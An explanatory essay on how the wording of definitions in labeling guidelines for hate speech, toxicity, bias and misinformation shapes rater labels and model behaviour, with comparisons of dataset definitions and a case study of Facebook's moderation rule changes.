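# How definitions of contested concepts in labeling rubrics shape model behavior

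## What a contested concept is and how its definition reaches a model

Many AI systems have to apply concepts whose meaning people dispute. Social media companies use software to search comments for hate speech, and chatbot developers want their systems to avoid toxic, biased or misleading answers. Developers usually teach a system such a concept by example. They hire raters (also called annotators or labelers), give them written guidelines, and ask them to label each item in a large collection, for example as "hateful" or "not hateful". A model then learns to reproduce the labels. The guidelines include a definition of the concept, which may be eleven numbered criteria or a single sentence. Whoever writes the definition either settles what the concept will mean for the system or leaves it open.

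Small choices in a definition can decide a label. *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024), a paper on whether hate speech models follow their datasets' definitions, gives the example "white men are trash." This sentence can count as hate speech only if the definition allows historically dominant groups to be targets. Two people who agree on what the sentence means and who wrote it can still disagree about the label because they disagree about what a rule against hate speech is for.

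### Essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) introduced the term "essentially contested" for concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes" among the people who use them. He began with two disagreements over a picture. If one person calls it an oil painting and another thinks the paint is tempera, they agree on what "oil painting" means and differ over a fact. If they disagree over whether it is a work of art, they may not agree on what "work of art" means. Gallie argued that some disputes of the second kind are genuine even though no argument can settle them, because respectable arguments and evidence support every side.

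His main illustration was an imaginary championship. Several teams play a game like skittles, each with its own style of bowling that relies on speed, direction or swerve. There are no points or judges, and the season never ends. "The champions" are the team that has played the game best, and every team's supporters say that is their own side. They all mean the same title in the same game, but nobody has a general principle for weighing speed against direction.

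Gallie drew seven conditions from the example. The concept must credit some valued achievement. That achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves. It must also be open, so new circumstances can change what counts in ways nobody can predict. Each party must know that others contest its use of the concept and must have some grasp of their criteria. Two more conditions separate a contested concept from a confused one. All parties must trace their use back to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly keep the exemplar's achievement alive or improve it. Democracy was one of Gallie's real cases. Some people give priority to the power of a majority to remove governments, others to equal access to office, and others to continuous participation by citizens, but all of them claim the same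 long tradition of revolt against inequality.

Hate speech fits Gallie's conditions imperfectly. People use the term to condemn, whereas they use Gallie's terms to praise, and it is hard to name an exemplar that everyone accepts. A critic could also argue, following an objection Gallie considered, that the term covers two separate concepts: attacks on anybody for a group trait, and attacks on groups with a history of subjection. Giving each concept its own name probably would not end the dispute, because platforms remove what they class as hate speech, and the two sides would still disagree about which kind of attack should be removed. For labeling, it is enough to call a concept contested if informed people dispute its correct application because they disagree about values as well as facts. Toxicity, bias and misinformation all qualify.

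Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought Gallie's idea into computer science. Researchers had been treating their disagreement over mathematical definitions of a fair algorithm as a technical one. Jacobs and Wallach held that the definitions expressed different understandings of fairness, so the argument was about values, and that conducting it in mathematics shut out the people the algorithms would affect. A labeling guideline can shut them out in the same way, since few people outside a project read it.

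### From broad concept to label

Social scientists were measuring disputed concepts long before machine learning researchers did. The political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, described four levels of measurement. The first is the background concept, which is everything people associate with a term. A researcher narrows this to a systematized concept, which is one specific formulation and usually an explicit definition. The researcher then uses the definition to build indicators, which are procedures for scoring cases, and applies them to produce the scores. For hate speech, the background concept is the whole public argument about the term, the systematized concept is one platform's or one dataset's definition, and the scores are the labels. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), who adapted the scheme to AI in *Position*, place guidelines for raters, classifiers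 and rules for combining scores at the third level, as measuring instruments.

Concepts vary in how much choice they leave about their definition. Adcock and Collier put "triangle," which has a single accepted formulation, at one extreme and "democracy" at the other. They warn that even democracy can't be defined in just any way, because a community recognizes only a limited range of meanings at any given time, and a researcher who goes outside that range will lose the audience. For example, everybody would think it a mistake to define hate speech to include rude remarks about the weather, but including rude remarks about men would seem wrong to some people and obviously right to others.

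The scheme helps separate two complaints. Someone who objects to the label on "white men are trash" may think that the raters misapplied the definition or that the definition itself is wrong. Better rater training can address the first complaint but not the second, and it may make the labels worse in the objector's view, because well-trained raters apply the disputed definition more consistently.

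Machine learning projects often go from the background concept straight to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues discuss StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models reproduce stereotypes. Both define stereotypes so generally that they leave open questions such as whether a true generalization about a group can be one. The crowdworkers who built the test items had to rely on their own understandings, which may have contradicted each other. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, describe projects that skip the definition altogether, let crowdworkers label by intuition, and treat the classifier trained on those labels as the definition. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) points out that toxicity can't be observed directly, so any toxicity score rests on somebody's theory of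 what toxicity is, even if nobody wrote the theory down.

Writing a clear definition of a contested concept is hard. Agarwal and colleagues asked an expert on hateful content to grade three structured specifications of hate-based rhetoric. A language model had produced two of them, and the researchers had transcribed the third from a published study and its coding manual. All three scored 1 out of 5 for clarity. This is weak evidence because it comes from one expert, who was also a co-author, but it suggests that reading the existing literature carefully is not enough to produce a definition that raters can apply without guessing.

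### Agreement between raters

The usual check on labels is to give the same items to several raters and see how often they match. The raw percentage misleads when one label is rare. Two raters who each mark one comment in ten as hateful, entirely at random, will agree on 82% of comments. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

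A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of raters. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can be used when items have different numbers of raters. *RedactionBench* (2026), which concerns removing sensitive text from documents, uses alpha because most words need no removal and a careless labeler could otherwise look reliable. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that label imbalance and missing data both affect these estimates, so a kappa of 0.5 on one dataset and 0.6 on another may not show which raters did better.

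Agreement is also evidence only of reliability, not of validity. Jacobs and Wallach define reliability as, roughly, whether a measurement would come out the same if repeated, and validity as whether it captures what it should. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, which it defines as a new arrest within two years. Even if record-keepers agreed perfectly on who had been arrested, the figures would include false arrests and miss crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

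When raters disagree about a contested concept, they may have been careless, or they may have read closely and held different views. High agreement might come from a clear rule or from a group of raters who happen to think alike. Some projects use descriptive labeling, which is meant to collect raters' different views. Low agreement (a low kappa) is a failure only in prescriptive labeling, where everyone is supposed to apply one given rule.

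### Three routes from a definition to a model's behavior

**Labels that train a classifier.** A classifier is a model that assigns a label or a score to a text. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned general patterns of language and training it further on a smaller, chosen set of labeled examples. The examples contain texts and their labels but not the definition, so any part of the definition that the labels don't reflect is lost.

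Khurana and colleagues list the places where this can happen. The first is sampling. If the collection holds almost no comments about disabled people, the model learns nothing from a clause protecting them. Raters may then skim the guidelines or read them differently from how their author meant them. Most projects reduce several raters' labels to one by majority vote, which discards the minority's reading even when the guidelines gave no reason to prefer the majority's. Finally, the model can learn a shortcut during training, such as checking for a slur, that matches most of the labels but not the rule behind them.

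**Judgments that train a chatbot.** In preference training, a rater compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one using written guidelines. A second model learns to predict these picks, and developers adjust the chatbot toward answers that the second model scores highly. A model judge, a language model that scores or compares answers using a written rubric, can replace the rater. The result also depends on which requests are sampled, how the guidelines are interpreted, and how many raters' preferences are merged into one score. Unlike in ordinary labeling, the definition of hate speech is diluted because a single pick reflects accuracy, tone and usefulness together. The definition affects the pick only when the two answers differ on hate speech and nothing else outweighs that difference. Its effect may appear as a refusal or a change of tone, which is harder to trace to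 a clause in the guidelines than a wrong label would be.

A developer can also write the definition into the instructions that a language model receives with each comment. This is much cheaper and requires no vote or extra training. However, the model still has its prior, the understanding of the concept it gained from earlier training, which may override the definition or fill its gaps.

In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) study how political scientists use language models to sort documents, and they worry about models filling gaps in definitions. They distinguish errors that come from an incomplete definition from errors in applying a complete one. Human raters make an analyst notice an incomplete definition by asking whether labor strikes count or how many people make a protest. A language model will "fail silently", producing plausible labels from an instruction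 as bare as "Classify as protest: yes/no". Yet working codebooks (the social scientist's term for guidelines) differ a good deal. Of the four that Halterman and Keith compared, one requires at least three participants, another requires "a large number", and a third sets no minimum. A sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows describes a protest under the codebook that includes riots, but not under the one that excludes violence by participants.

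They then simulated a study of how protests affect votes, in which peaceful protests had a small positive effect and violent events a strong negative one. With a complete codebook, a standard statistical correction that combined 1,000 expert labels with 10,000 model labels recovered the true effect. With a codebook that didn't mention violence, the estimate was wrong in every setting, and using a more accurate model only reduced the spread around the wrong value. This argument holds only if a complete codebook fixes one correct label for each document. For hate speech, that is true at best after someone has chosen among the rival definitions, and the simulation doesn't show which one to choose.

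A definition can also change when researchers copy it. The 2017 hate speech dataset by Davidson and colleagues defines hate speech by reference to "a targeted group" and names no traits. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), a study of model priors, gave models a definition under Davidson's name that adds a list of traits, including race, religion and gender. The list could affect how a model labels a sentence about white men, since the model might check for race and gender and find both.

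### "White men are trash" under three definitions

Some definitions of hate speech exclude dominant groups as targets. The guidelines of the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, for example, place men and white people out of scope. Under such a definition, the correct label for "men are trash" is "not hateful", and a rater who finds the sentence hateful has to set that reaction aside. A classifier trained on these labels has to learn that "are trash" makes a sentence hateful after the names of some groups but not others, which it can do only if the training comments include enough examples of both.

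Some definitions of hate speech, such as the one used for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, protect everybody, including dominant groups. They treat race and gender as protected characteristics, which are traits for which a rule forbids attacking people. Under such a definition, a comment that attacks men for being men should be labeled "hateful". But in that corpus, Khurana and colleagues found one comment calling men trash that was labeled "hate" and two that had the opposite label. They report this as inconsistent labeling. It may reflect differences between the comments, or raters who did not share the definition's view of who can be a target.

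Davidson's definition leaves the question open, so the label depends on which rater reads the sentence. It would be unfair to call either "hateful" or "not hateful" a rater's error. Someone who later downloads the dataset sees the label next to the sentence, with no sign that the guidelines never addressed the question.

### How a gap in a rule can grow

An invented example shows how the size of such a difference can change between guidelines, labels and model. Of 1,000 comments, 100 are hateful under any reasonable definition, 850 under none, and 50 only under a broad one. Three raters label each comment and the majority decides. A narrow rule excludes the 50 disputed comments, but each rater still marks a disputed comment hateful 20% of the time by mistake. If the rule doesn't address these comments, raters follow their own views and each marks them hateful 60% of the time. With a broad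 rule that raters follow as faithfully as the narrow one, the rate would be 80%.

If p is the chance that one rater marks a comment hateful, the chance that at least two of three raters do is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is 0.104 for p = 0.2 and 0.648 for p = 0.6. Multiplying by 50 gives the expected number of disputed comments that are labeled hateful. Suppose we then train a classifier that can separate the three groups of comments but cannot tell the 50 disputed ones apart, and that always predicts the more likely label.

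| Rule | One rater marks a disputed comment hateful | Majority does | Disputed comments labeled hateful | Disputed comments the classifier flags | Kappa, all 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20% | 10.4% | about 5 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Silent | 60% | 64.8% | about 32 | 50 | 0.89 |
| Broad | 80% | 89.6% | about 45 | 50 | 0.93 |

The labels produced under the narrow and silent rules differ on about 27 comments, but the classifiers trained on them differ on all 50 disputed comments. Training removes the raters' five or so mistakes under the narrow rule, but under the silent rule it turns a 60–40 split of opinion into a uniform policy, the same one a broad rule would have produced, although nobody chose a broad rule. The problem barely shows in kappa, which stays near 0.9 under all three rules because the raters agree on the 950 easy comments. On the 50 disputed comments alone, kappa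 would be zero under each rule.

The result assumes that raters judge independently, that they never err on the 950 easy comments, that every disputed comment has the same chance of a hateful mark, and that new comments resemble the training ones. Any of these assumptions may not hold. For example, suppose that under the silent rule half the disputed comments have a 90% chance of a hateful mark and the other half have a 30% chance. The average is still 60%, and about 30 comments still receive the hateful label, but a classifier that could tell the two halves apart would flag 25 of the disputed comments instead of all 50.

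Whether the labels are independent matters more. Suppose that the same three people label everything, that each holds a firm view about the whole disputed group, and that 60% of the people available for hire hold the broad view. Then there is about a 65% chance that all 50 comments are labeled hateful and a 35% chance that none are, so the policy depends on who was hired. Many real classifiers also output a score and let the user choose the cutoff. In this example, the disputed comments would score about 0.10 under the narrow rule and 0.65 under the silent one. Under the silent rule, a platform would delete all 50 comments if its cutoff were 0.5 and none if it were 0.7.

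## Comparing written definitions of hate speech, toxicity, bias and misinformation

Comparing a definition with others is the easiest way to find out what it leaves open. Researchers have released at least twenty English-language hate speech datasets, usually with some account of the definition used for labeling. The definitions from four well-known datasets show how much the wording varies.

### Four definitions of hate speech

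The oldest of the four is a checklist in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) of eleven things a tweet might do, such as using a sexist or racial slur, negatively stereotyping a minority, or defending xenophobia. Six of the eleven items mention a minority. Waseem, who now publishes as Talat, and Hovy derived some items by inverting the privileges described in Peggy McIntosh's essay on white privilege, and took others from common sense.

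Several items on the list require further judgment. To apply the fourth, a rater must decide whether a criticism of a minority rests on "a well founded argument". The fifth covers tweets that promote hate speech without using it, which is circular in a list meant to identify hate speech. The list also conflates hate speech with offensiveness, since the line above the items reads "A tweet is offensive if it".

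In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) sought to distinguish hate speech from other offensive language. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred toward "a targeted group", or that the speaker intends as derogatory, humiliating or insulting to its members. Raters chose between hate speech, offensive language that is not hate speech, and neither. The paper opens by noting a consensus that hate speech targets disadvantaged groups, but its definition omits the word "disadvantaged".

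The two approaches treat sexist insults differently. Under Waseem and Hovy's list, a sexist slur is enough for a tweet to meet the definition. Davidson and colleagues told their raters that a word, however offensive, does not by itself make a tweet hate speech, and the raters tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive. The definition doesn't rank sexism below racism, so that ranking probably came from the raters. The researchers had picked all 24,802 tweets because they contained terms from a hate speech lexicon, but a majority of raters marked only 5% as hate speech and 76% as offensive.

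Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, kept most of Davidson's wording, extended it to individuals, and added an open-ended list of grounds: "attributes such as" race, gender, religion, disability, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. The sentence can be read as requiring all hate speech to involve a group trait, or as requiring this only of insults to a group. On the second reading, any expression of hatred toward an individual counts, even if it stems from a personal dispute.

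Founta and colleagues also found out how many distinctions raters could use. They started with separate definitions of offensive language, abusive language, hate speech, aggressive behavior and cyberbullying. In one trial, they collected 10 to 20 new judgments on each of 88 tweets that raters had already marked as inappropriate. Raters mostly disagreed about which label fit. The researchers dropped cyberbullying, which is normally repeated and so hard to recognize in a single tweet, and merged offensive, abusive and aggressive into one category. To choose its name, they ran the task once with each of the three words and got similar results, which suggests that the differences between those definitions had little effect on raters' choices. They kept hate speech as a separate label because raters' use of it did not correlate significantly with their use of the others.

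The Measuring Hate Speech corpus uses a scale instead of a yes-or-no question. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, described eight levels, running from speech that supports a group to speech that calls for its extermination. They took eight protected characteristics from American hate crime law and included both dominant and subjugated groups. Raters name the groups that a comment targets and answer ten questions about it, including how disrespectful it is, whether it dehumanizes anyone, and whether it is hate speech.

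A statistical model then turns the answers into a single score, as Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*. For any two neighboring answers to a question, the model assumes:

log(chance of the higher answer / chance of the lower answer) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is how extreme the question is (a question about genocide ranks high), α is how much it takes for this rater to call something hateful, and τ is how hard it is to move from one answer to the next. If θ − δ − τ is 1, a rater with an α of 0 will favor the higher answer by about 2.7 to 1, and a rater with an α of 2 will favor the lower one by the same odds. In the model, the comment has one score, and the difference comes from the raters.

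The model accounts for raters who are consistently stricter or more lenient. It is less suited to disagreements over who can be a target, because each rater has only one α. If someone readily calls insults to women hateful, but not insults to men, the model will rate them as moderately strict about everything. Sachdeva and colleagues did record raters' own demographic traits, so researchers can study how a rater's identity interacts with the target's. Kennedy and colleagues call the differences that the model removes "bias", but when a concept is contested, people will consider some of them opinions. *Rating the Raters* (2026) still uses the scheme's account of hate speech and its ten questions to evaluate language models.

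### Five choices in a definition

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, drew on law and social science to set out five things that anyone defining hate speech should decide or deliberately leave open:

1. Which groups can be targets.
2. Whether dominant groups count. The answer can be yes, no, or only in severe cases such as calls for violence.
3. Whether the speaker matters. A definition might exempt people who reclaim a slur against their own group, or be harsher on people in power.
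4. What ties the abuse to the group, which can be a slur, a stereotype or a group characteristic.
5. What the words are liable to cause, from insult to violence.

Applied to the four definitions, the criteria give the following picture.

| | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson and colleagues | Founta and colleagues | Kennedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target groups | Minorities; anyone, for sexist or racial slurs | Any "targeted group" | Six traits, as examples | Eight traits |
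| Dominant groups | Mostly outside the list | Left open | Left open | Included |
| Speaker | Left open, though an offensive screen name can count | Left open | Left open | No question about it |
| Link to the group | Slurs and stereotypes, among others | Left open | Left open | Rater names the group |
| Effect | Silencing, distortion, promotion of violent crime | Hatred, humiliation, insult; threats in extreme cases | Hatred, humiliation, insult | Graded, from disrespect to genocide |

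These definitions treat the hashtag #BanIslam differently. Waseem and Hovy name it in their list, so a tweet that supports it meets their criteria. Under Davidson's definition, a rater has to decide whether wanting to ban a religion expresses hatred toward the people who practice it. Founta's definition mentions religion, which makes a "hateful" label more likely, but raters still have to decide the same question. In Measuring Hate Speech, raters could mark the comment as disrespectful to Muslims without calling it violent, and its score would reflect both answers. Khurana and colleagues note that Dutch law protects believers from attack but broadly allows attacks on their religion. They think the hashtag is clearly harmful to Muslims, and that other cases will be harder to judge.

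Such gaps are common. Of the twenty datasets that Khurana and colleagues examined, none has a definition that takes the speaker into account, and fifteen don't specify whether dominant groups count. Leaving out the speaker is a particular problem for Davidson and colleagues, who justify their "offensive" category partly by noting that some African Americans use a version of a racial slur in everyday conversation. That reasoning depends on who is speaking, which raters often can't tell from a tweet.

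Khurana and colleagues treat a link to a group as the only compulsory element of hate speech. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but under their definition it isn't hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group. It becomes hate speech if the speaker adds a slur against that group. This requirement would rule out the broader reading of Founta's definition, in which hatred of an individual is enough.

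### The same label on different content

If definitions differ this much, two datasets with a "hate speech" label may hold different kinds of text. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, tested this on six datasets. They turned each message into a list of numbers representing its words' meanings, averaged the lists for each category, and measured the distances between the averages. The hate speech in Davidson's dataset was close to that in HatEval, a dataset about women and immigrants, but further from that in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. The sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset were closer to a general "toxic" category, taken from Wikipedia comments, than to the misogynous tweets in a dataset about misogyny.

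Fortuna and colleagues also measured how similar the messages within a category were to each other. They found that Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets were the most alike and Davidson's hate speech was among the most varied, which they take as a sign that specific categories such as racism are well defined. Another explanation is that a single user wrote 96% of those racist tweets, as Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) report in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*. One person's tweets, many of them about Islam, would resemble each other under almost any definition.

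Fortuna and colleagues also ran the datasets through Perspective, a public tool that scores comments for toxicity. It recognized hate speech better in Davidson's dataset than in HatEval, and did worst on the hateful Wikipedia comments. This is weak evidence about definitions, because false alarms lower F1, the measure they used, more when the target category is rare, and hateful comments made up a small part of the Wikipedia data. The distances between categories are also weak evidence, since they partly reflect topic and writing style. The study shows that categories with the same label can differ in content, but not how much of the difference comes from the definitions.

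Toxicity is defined less clearly than hate speech. The Wikipedia comments come from a public competition run by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, and Fortuna and colleagues could not find any definitions of the competition's categories. They assumed that it used Perspective's definition, which calls a comment toxic if it is likely to make people leave a discussion. The instructions treat insults, threats and obscenity as types of toxicity, but 301 comments are labeled "insult" and 317 are labeled "obscene" without also being labeled "toxic". These are a small share of about 160,000 comments, but they show that some raters or some step in processing did not treat toxicity as the broader category.

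### Bias and misinformation

Research on bias often offers no definition to compare. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Many gave vague or inconsistent reasons for their work and did not explain why the behavior they measured was harmful, or to whom. Some papers were about allocation, as when a system unfairly denies people jobs or loans, and others were about representation, as when a system demeans a group. The methods often fit the stated concern poorly, so a paper might open with unfair hiring and then measure associations between words. In work on chatbots, "bias" can also mean political bias.

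In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four benchmarks, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, that measure stereotyping with pairs of contrasting sentences. One ambiguity they found is whether the second sentence should reverse a stereotype or simply lack one. If the first sentence were "She was bad at math", the second could be "He was bad at math", "She was good at math" or "She was bad at tennis", and a model's preference for the first sentence would mean something different in each case.

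Researchers label different things as misinformation, even though whether a statement is false is often a matter of fact. Wang (2017), in *"Liar, Liar Pants on Fire"*, collected about 12,800 short statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale of truthfulness. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, labeled outlets, so an accurate story from a listed site would count as fake news and a false one from a respected newspaper would not. Wardle and Derakhshan (2017), in *Information Disorder*, distinguished misinformation, which is false but not meant to harm, from disinformation, which is false and knowingly spread to do harm. A rater who sees only a post can seldom judge that intent.

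Suppose a newspaper reports that a healthy doctor died two weeks after a vaccination and that the cause is unknown. The report is true, the source is reputable and nobody intends harm, so definitions based on accuracy, source or intent would not count it as misinformation. Yet many readers may conclude that the vaccine killed him. A definition has to include misleading content to cover this report, and raters then have to predict what readers will infer.

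For *A survey of expert views on misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023) asked 150 academics who study misinformation how they define it. The most popular definition was false and misleading information, but the experts disagreed about whether intent matters and what kinds of content qualify. In *Misinformation researchers are wrong*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2024) objects to this broad definition. He argues that outright fabrication is fairly rare in Western democracies, while misleading content is everywhere, including in mainstream journalism, and that judgments about what is misleading depend too much on the judge's own opinions to support a science of it. Raters may still be able to label misleading posts, but his argument suggests that the labels will depend heavily on who the raters are, much as they do for hate speech.

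### One shared definition or many

Fortuna and colleagues advise researchers to reuse existing categories, to justify any new one with examples, and to show how it relates to the others. Otherwise, they argue, people duplicate each other's work and can't combine datasets that cost a lot to label. Shared categories would also make results easier to compare, since without them classifiers that score well on different datasets might be doing different tasks.

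Khurana and colleagues think the right definition of hate speech depends on its purpose. A social media company may want a broad definition to keep its users comfortable, whereas a system that helps enforce criminal law should flag only clear violations. In their example, based on Dutch law, insulting a group counts if the insult is based on race or religion but not if it is based on gender. A rater who follows that rule won't flag some sexist insults that most platforms would probably want to remove. The law also varies between neighboring countries, since Belgium, unlike the Netherlands, treats language as a protected ground.

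In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) break 20 definitions into 14 elements and build a common core from four of them: a form of communication, a target, problematic content, and the attributes under attack. Users can add modules to this core, such as a list of traits or a clause on implicit hate. They recommend against making protected groups the defining factor, because which groups are protected varies with culture and law. Their core refers instead to "inherent characteristics" that members of a group share.

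Because that core has no list of protected groups, it seems to cover "white men are trash" and might also cover an attack on tall people. Leaving out the list therefore settles the dispute about dominant groups in favor of including them. This seems to strengthen the case for fitted definitions, but that case depends on researchers writing down their choices in comparable terms, which they did not do for most of the twenty datasets. Sharing a set of questions, as Khurana and colleagues propose, would give researchers much of the comparability that Fortuna and colleagues want without committing everyone to the same answers.

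### What documents cannot show

Written definitions show what raters were told, but they are a much poorer guide to what ended up in a dataset, partly because researchers choose the texts before anyone applies a definition. Hate speech is rare (under 3% of Twitter posts, by an estimate Rahman and colleagues cite), so most projects search for it. Founta and colleagues added tweets that were strongly negative and contained at least one offensive word. Abusive and hateful labels made up almost half of the judgments on those tweets, compared with about 4% in a random sample of the same size. Their definition of hate speech doesn't require an offensive word, but their sampling made politely worded hate speech scarce.

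Raters also bring their own ideas. Waseem and Hovy labeled their tweets themselves, then had an outside reviewer, a gender studies student, check the labels. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84, but 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism. One was over a tweet telling a contestant on a cooking show that others had "fought hard too. It's not just you, Kat." Waseem and Hovy thought the tweet singled out a woman, while the reviewer thought it was about how hard the contestants had worked. Both had the list of eleven criteria, which doesn't cover this case.

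Labels sometimes differ even when the text and the definition stay the same. Khurana and colleagues cite earlier research that found retweets of the same message with different labels in Founta's dataset.

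## What happened when platforms changed their moderation rules

Social media platforms rewrite their definitions while reviewers and software are applying them, so a rewrite can show what wording does to decisions about real posts. Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021, has the fullest public record, partly from leaked documents and partly from figures the company publishes. Reading that record means keeping a change of definition apart from a change of enforcement. The number of posts a platform removes is:

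removals = posts × share that break the rule × share of those that the platform removes + mistaken removals

A new definition changes the share of posts that break the rule, while new enforcement changes how many of those posts the platform removes and how many others it removes by mistake. Users may also post differently after either change.

### White men and black children in 2017

In 2008, Facebook's rules for content reviewers fit on one page and ended with an instruction to take down "anything else that makes you feel uncomfortable". By 2013, the rulebook was 15,000 words long. In June 2017, ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, published the contents of the company's internal training documents. According to one slide, the rules protected white men from hate speech but not female drivers or black children.

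Facebook protected groups defined by race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, or serious disability or disease. A group defined by two of these traits was also protected. If a group combined a protected trait with an unprotected one, it was only a "subset", and users had much more freedom to attack it. White men were therefore protected, but Black children were only a subset because the list left out age.

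The same rule explains two decisions that looked inconsistent. Clay Higgins, a Republican congressman, called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left his post up because "radicalized" limited the target to a subset of Muslims. The poet Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist, and Facebook deleted the post and disabled her account for a week.

Facebook does not seem to have had black children in mind when it made the rule. A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that subgroups such as female drivers hadn't seemed especially sensitive, and that the default was to allow speech. The company added exceptions when it disliked the rule's results. After Syrian refugees began arriving in Europe, for example, it made migrants a "quasi-protected" group, which users could call "filthy" but not "filth".

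Facebook's public definition showed none of this. That same month, *Hard Questions*, by Facebook vice president Allan (2017), defined hate speech as anything that "directly attacks people" based on their protected characteristics. A reader would naturally think that this covered an attack on black children. Anyone comparing platforms by their published definitions would have missed the clause that decided the case.

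The law professor Danielle Citron told ProPublica that such color-blind rules "protect the people who least need it". Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, replied that rules for a global community would not always lead to perfect outcomes. Citron objects to treating all races and genders alike, a separate issue from the subset rule. Someone who wants equal protection for white men could still think it absurd that adding the word "children" removed protection from Black people.

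Facebook added age to its list after the article, which protected Black children but left poor children and Indian taxi drivers unprotected. For ProPublica's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, reporters asked the company about 49 decisions that readers disputed, and it admitted mistakes in 22. Readers sent in cases they thought were wrong, so these figures don't show the usual error rate. The decisions that Facebook defended are better evidence about the definition. Better-trained reviewers would have made the same decision in two of these cases: Facebook deleted "Men really are trash" as a gender-based attack, and it kept a photo that mocked a Black man with stereotypes about food because the photo contained no explicit attack on a protected group.

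Facebook later reversed the default. Older versions in the change log of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy protect "all subsets" of protected groups from the most severe attacks, except people described as having committed violent or sexual crimes. The current policy also gives some protection to traits such as occupation when a post mentions them together with a protected trait.

### The "worst of the worst" project

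Facebook kept treating all races and genders alike, and in mid-2019 it began letting software delete hate speech without human review. According to an internal document from April 2020, roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of statements of contempt, inferiority and disgust directed at white people and men. Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg, who reported the figure in the *Washington Post* in November 2021, note that the document doesn't make clear what period it covers.

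A neutral definition doesn't produce such a lopsided result by itself. Facebook's researchers found that the software concentrated on mild but common phrases, such as "men are pigs", and missed rarer and more harmful ones. The company had also barred the software from automatically deleting many slurs, because it could not reliably tell an attack from friendly use within a group. In a hypothetical example, users post 1,000 contemptuous remarks about men or white people in plain words and 1,000 attacks on minorities, 800 of which rely on slurs that the software may not delete. If the software catches 900 of the remarks about men or white people and 100 of the remaining 200 attacks on minorities, 90% of its deletions concern men or white people. The definition contributed by making "men are pigs" as serious a violation as a racist attack, so the software had no instruction to prioritize the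 racist attack.

In 2019, Facebook's researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech by how harmful they were. Of the ten rated most harmful, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers also visited white conservatives in Southern states, who largely agreed with these ratings.

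The researchers proposed that the software should automatically delete hate speech only when it targeted people who were Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ or of more than one race. It would still delete direct threats against anybody, and human reviewers would still look at posts that users reported. In February 2020, Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of public policy, and other executives rejected most of the plan. A document prepared for Kaplan warned of objections from "conservative partners". Facebook said the plan would have automatically removed less of some kinds of hate speech, such as claims that women are inferior. The plan did have this drawback, because the five groups did not include women or Mexicans.

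The executives did approve one part. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) report in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* that engineers reclassified contempt for "Whites", "men" and "Americans" as "low-sensitivity", so the software stopped deleting it. As a result, Facebook deleted about 10,000 fewer posts a day. For comparison, Allan had said that in spring 2017 Facebook deleted a total of 66,000 posts reported as hate speech a week, or about 9,400 a day.

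Facebook changed its enforcement but not its written definition, which still counted contempt for white people as hate speech, and users could still report it. Rashad Robinson and Arisha Hatch of Color of Change, a civil rights group, had long complained about how Facebook treated Black users, and Hatch welcomed a system that "takes power and historical dynamics into account". Black users had told reporters that they wrote "wipipo" for "white people" to get past the software, and one group of Black women had stopped writing "men are trash". Kaplan's side argued that a platform should not protect some groups more than others. After the change, people who agreed with him could also complain that Facebook's practice no longer matched its published rule.

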